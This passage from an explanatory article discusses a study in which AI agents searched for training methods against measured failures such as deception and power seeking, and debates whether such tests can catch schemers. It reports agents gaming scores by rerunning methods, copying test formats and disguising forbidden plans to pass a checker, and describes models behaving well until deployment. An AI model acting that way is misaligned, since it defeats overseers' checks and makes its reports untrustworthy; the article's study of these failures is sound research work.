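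The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations. When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement didn't generalise, much like the behaviour of the CoinRun agents that had only seen the coin in one place.

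Most of the methods were familiar. For power seeking, 95 per cent of the proposals were to train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. This supports Pope's view that existing tools can do a lot, at least against measurable failures.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper about at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they contributed 30 ideas covering seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 per cent for the humans.

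However, the humans never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't revise them. The winning automated method was the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows how much an agent can gain from many attempts that each take few resources, but not that the agents' first ideas were better than the humans'.

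The ten winning methods may also have made models worse at following instructions. Scores for this fell with all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the tests were too small to show whether these drops were real or due to chance. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks, and that kind of training has led models to cheat before.

In a further trial, the agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Using only about 2,400 training examples, they raised its alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. But the score came from the same kind of simulated conversation that the agents had been trying to improve.

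The agents sometimes pursued a proxy themselves. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of the tests or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the checker. None of the confirmed cheats became a winning method, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

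### Failures that nobody has measured

All ten failures had names and public tests before the agents started work. Even the unseen tests measured a failure that the agents knew they were supposed to fix. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a new or rare failure may have no test, which leaves their agents with nothing to improve.

Yudkowsky had already made a general form of this objection in 2024, in a dialogue called *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. A salesman for a pyramid scheme argues that everyone who invested has received 144 per cent of their money back after two years, so the next investors will too. He dismisses any other prediction as mere theory. His opponent points out that an honest fund and a fraud paying earlier investors with new investors' money would both have made those payments, so any prediction depends on a theory about where the money comes from. In the same way,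 good behaviour in training can't distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from a schemer waiting for deployment.

Some readers thought the salesman was a caricature, and optimists about AI, such as Pope, do have theories too. One reader pointed out that the machine-learning experts who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe far outnumber the economists who trust pyramid schemes. Expert opinion doesn't settle the question, but this is a real weakness in the comparison. We distrust offers like the salesman's because many similar schemes have collapsed, and we have no comparable record of advanced AI systems that behaved well until they could safely misbehave.

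There is better evidence that developers' tests can miss serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. As the objection predicts, it added tests for the behaviours involved after the failure, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. But Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive models, and suspects that changes to its RL and alignment training were responsible. Ordinary training may therefore have been reducing part of the problem even though the audits had underestimated it.

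Defenders of ordinary methods can argue that a method with no results can't be called necessary. This is a fair objection to adopting a particular alternative. Agent theory, for example, would have a much stronger case if it had prevented even one proxy goal in a small trained agent. But the objection doesn't show that ordinary methods will be enough, because a problem can be real before anyone has a solution. Existing methods aren't limited to failures someone has already seen, though, since training for minimax regret can sometimes expose an unknown proxy.

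Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer defenders of trial and error with the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the early engines by tinkering. As they raised pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, governments investigated, and safety came to depend on a deeper theory of heat. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect AI to need theory for the same reason once it operates far outside its training conditions. The history also partly supports tinkering, since working engines and their failures came before the theory that made them safer. But engineers could study an exploded boiler and build a better one, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers of a sufficiently powerful AI will get that second chance.
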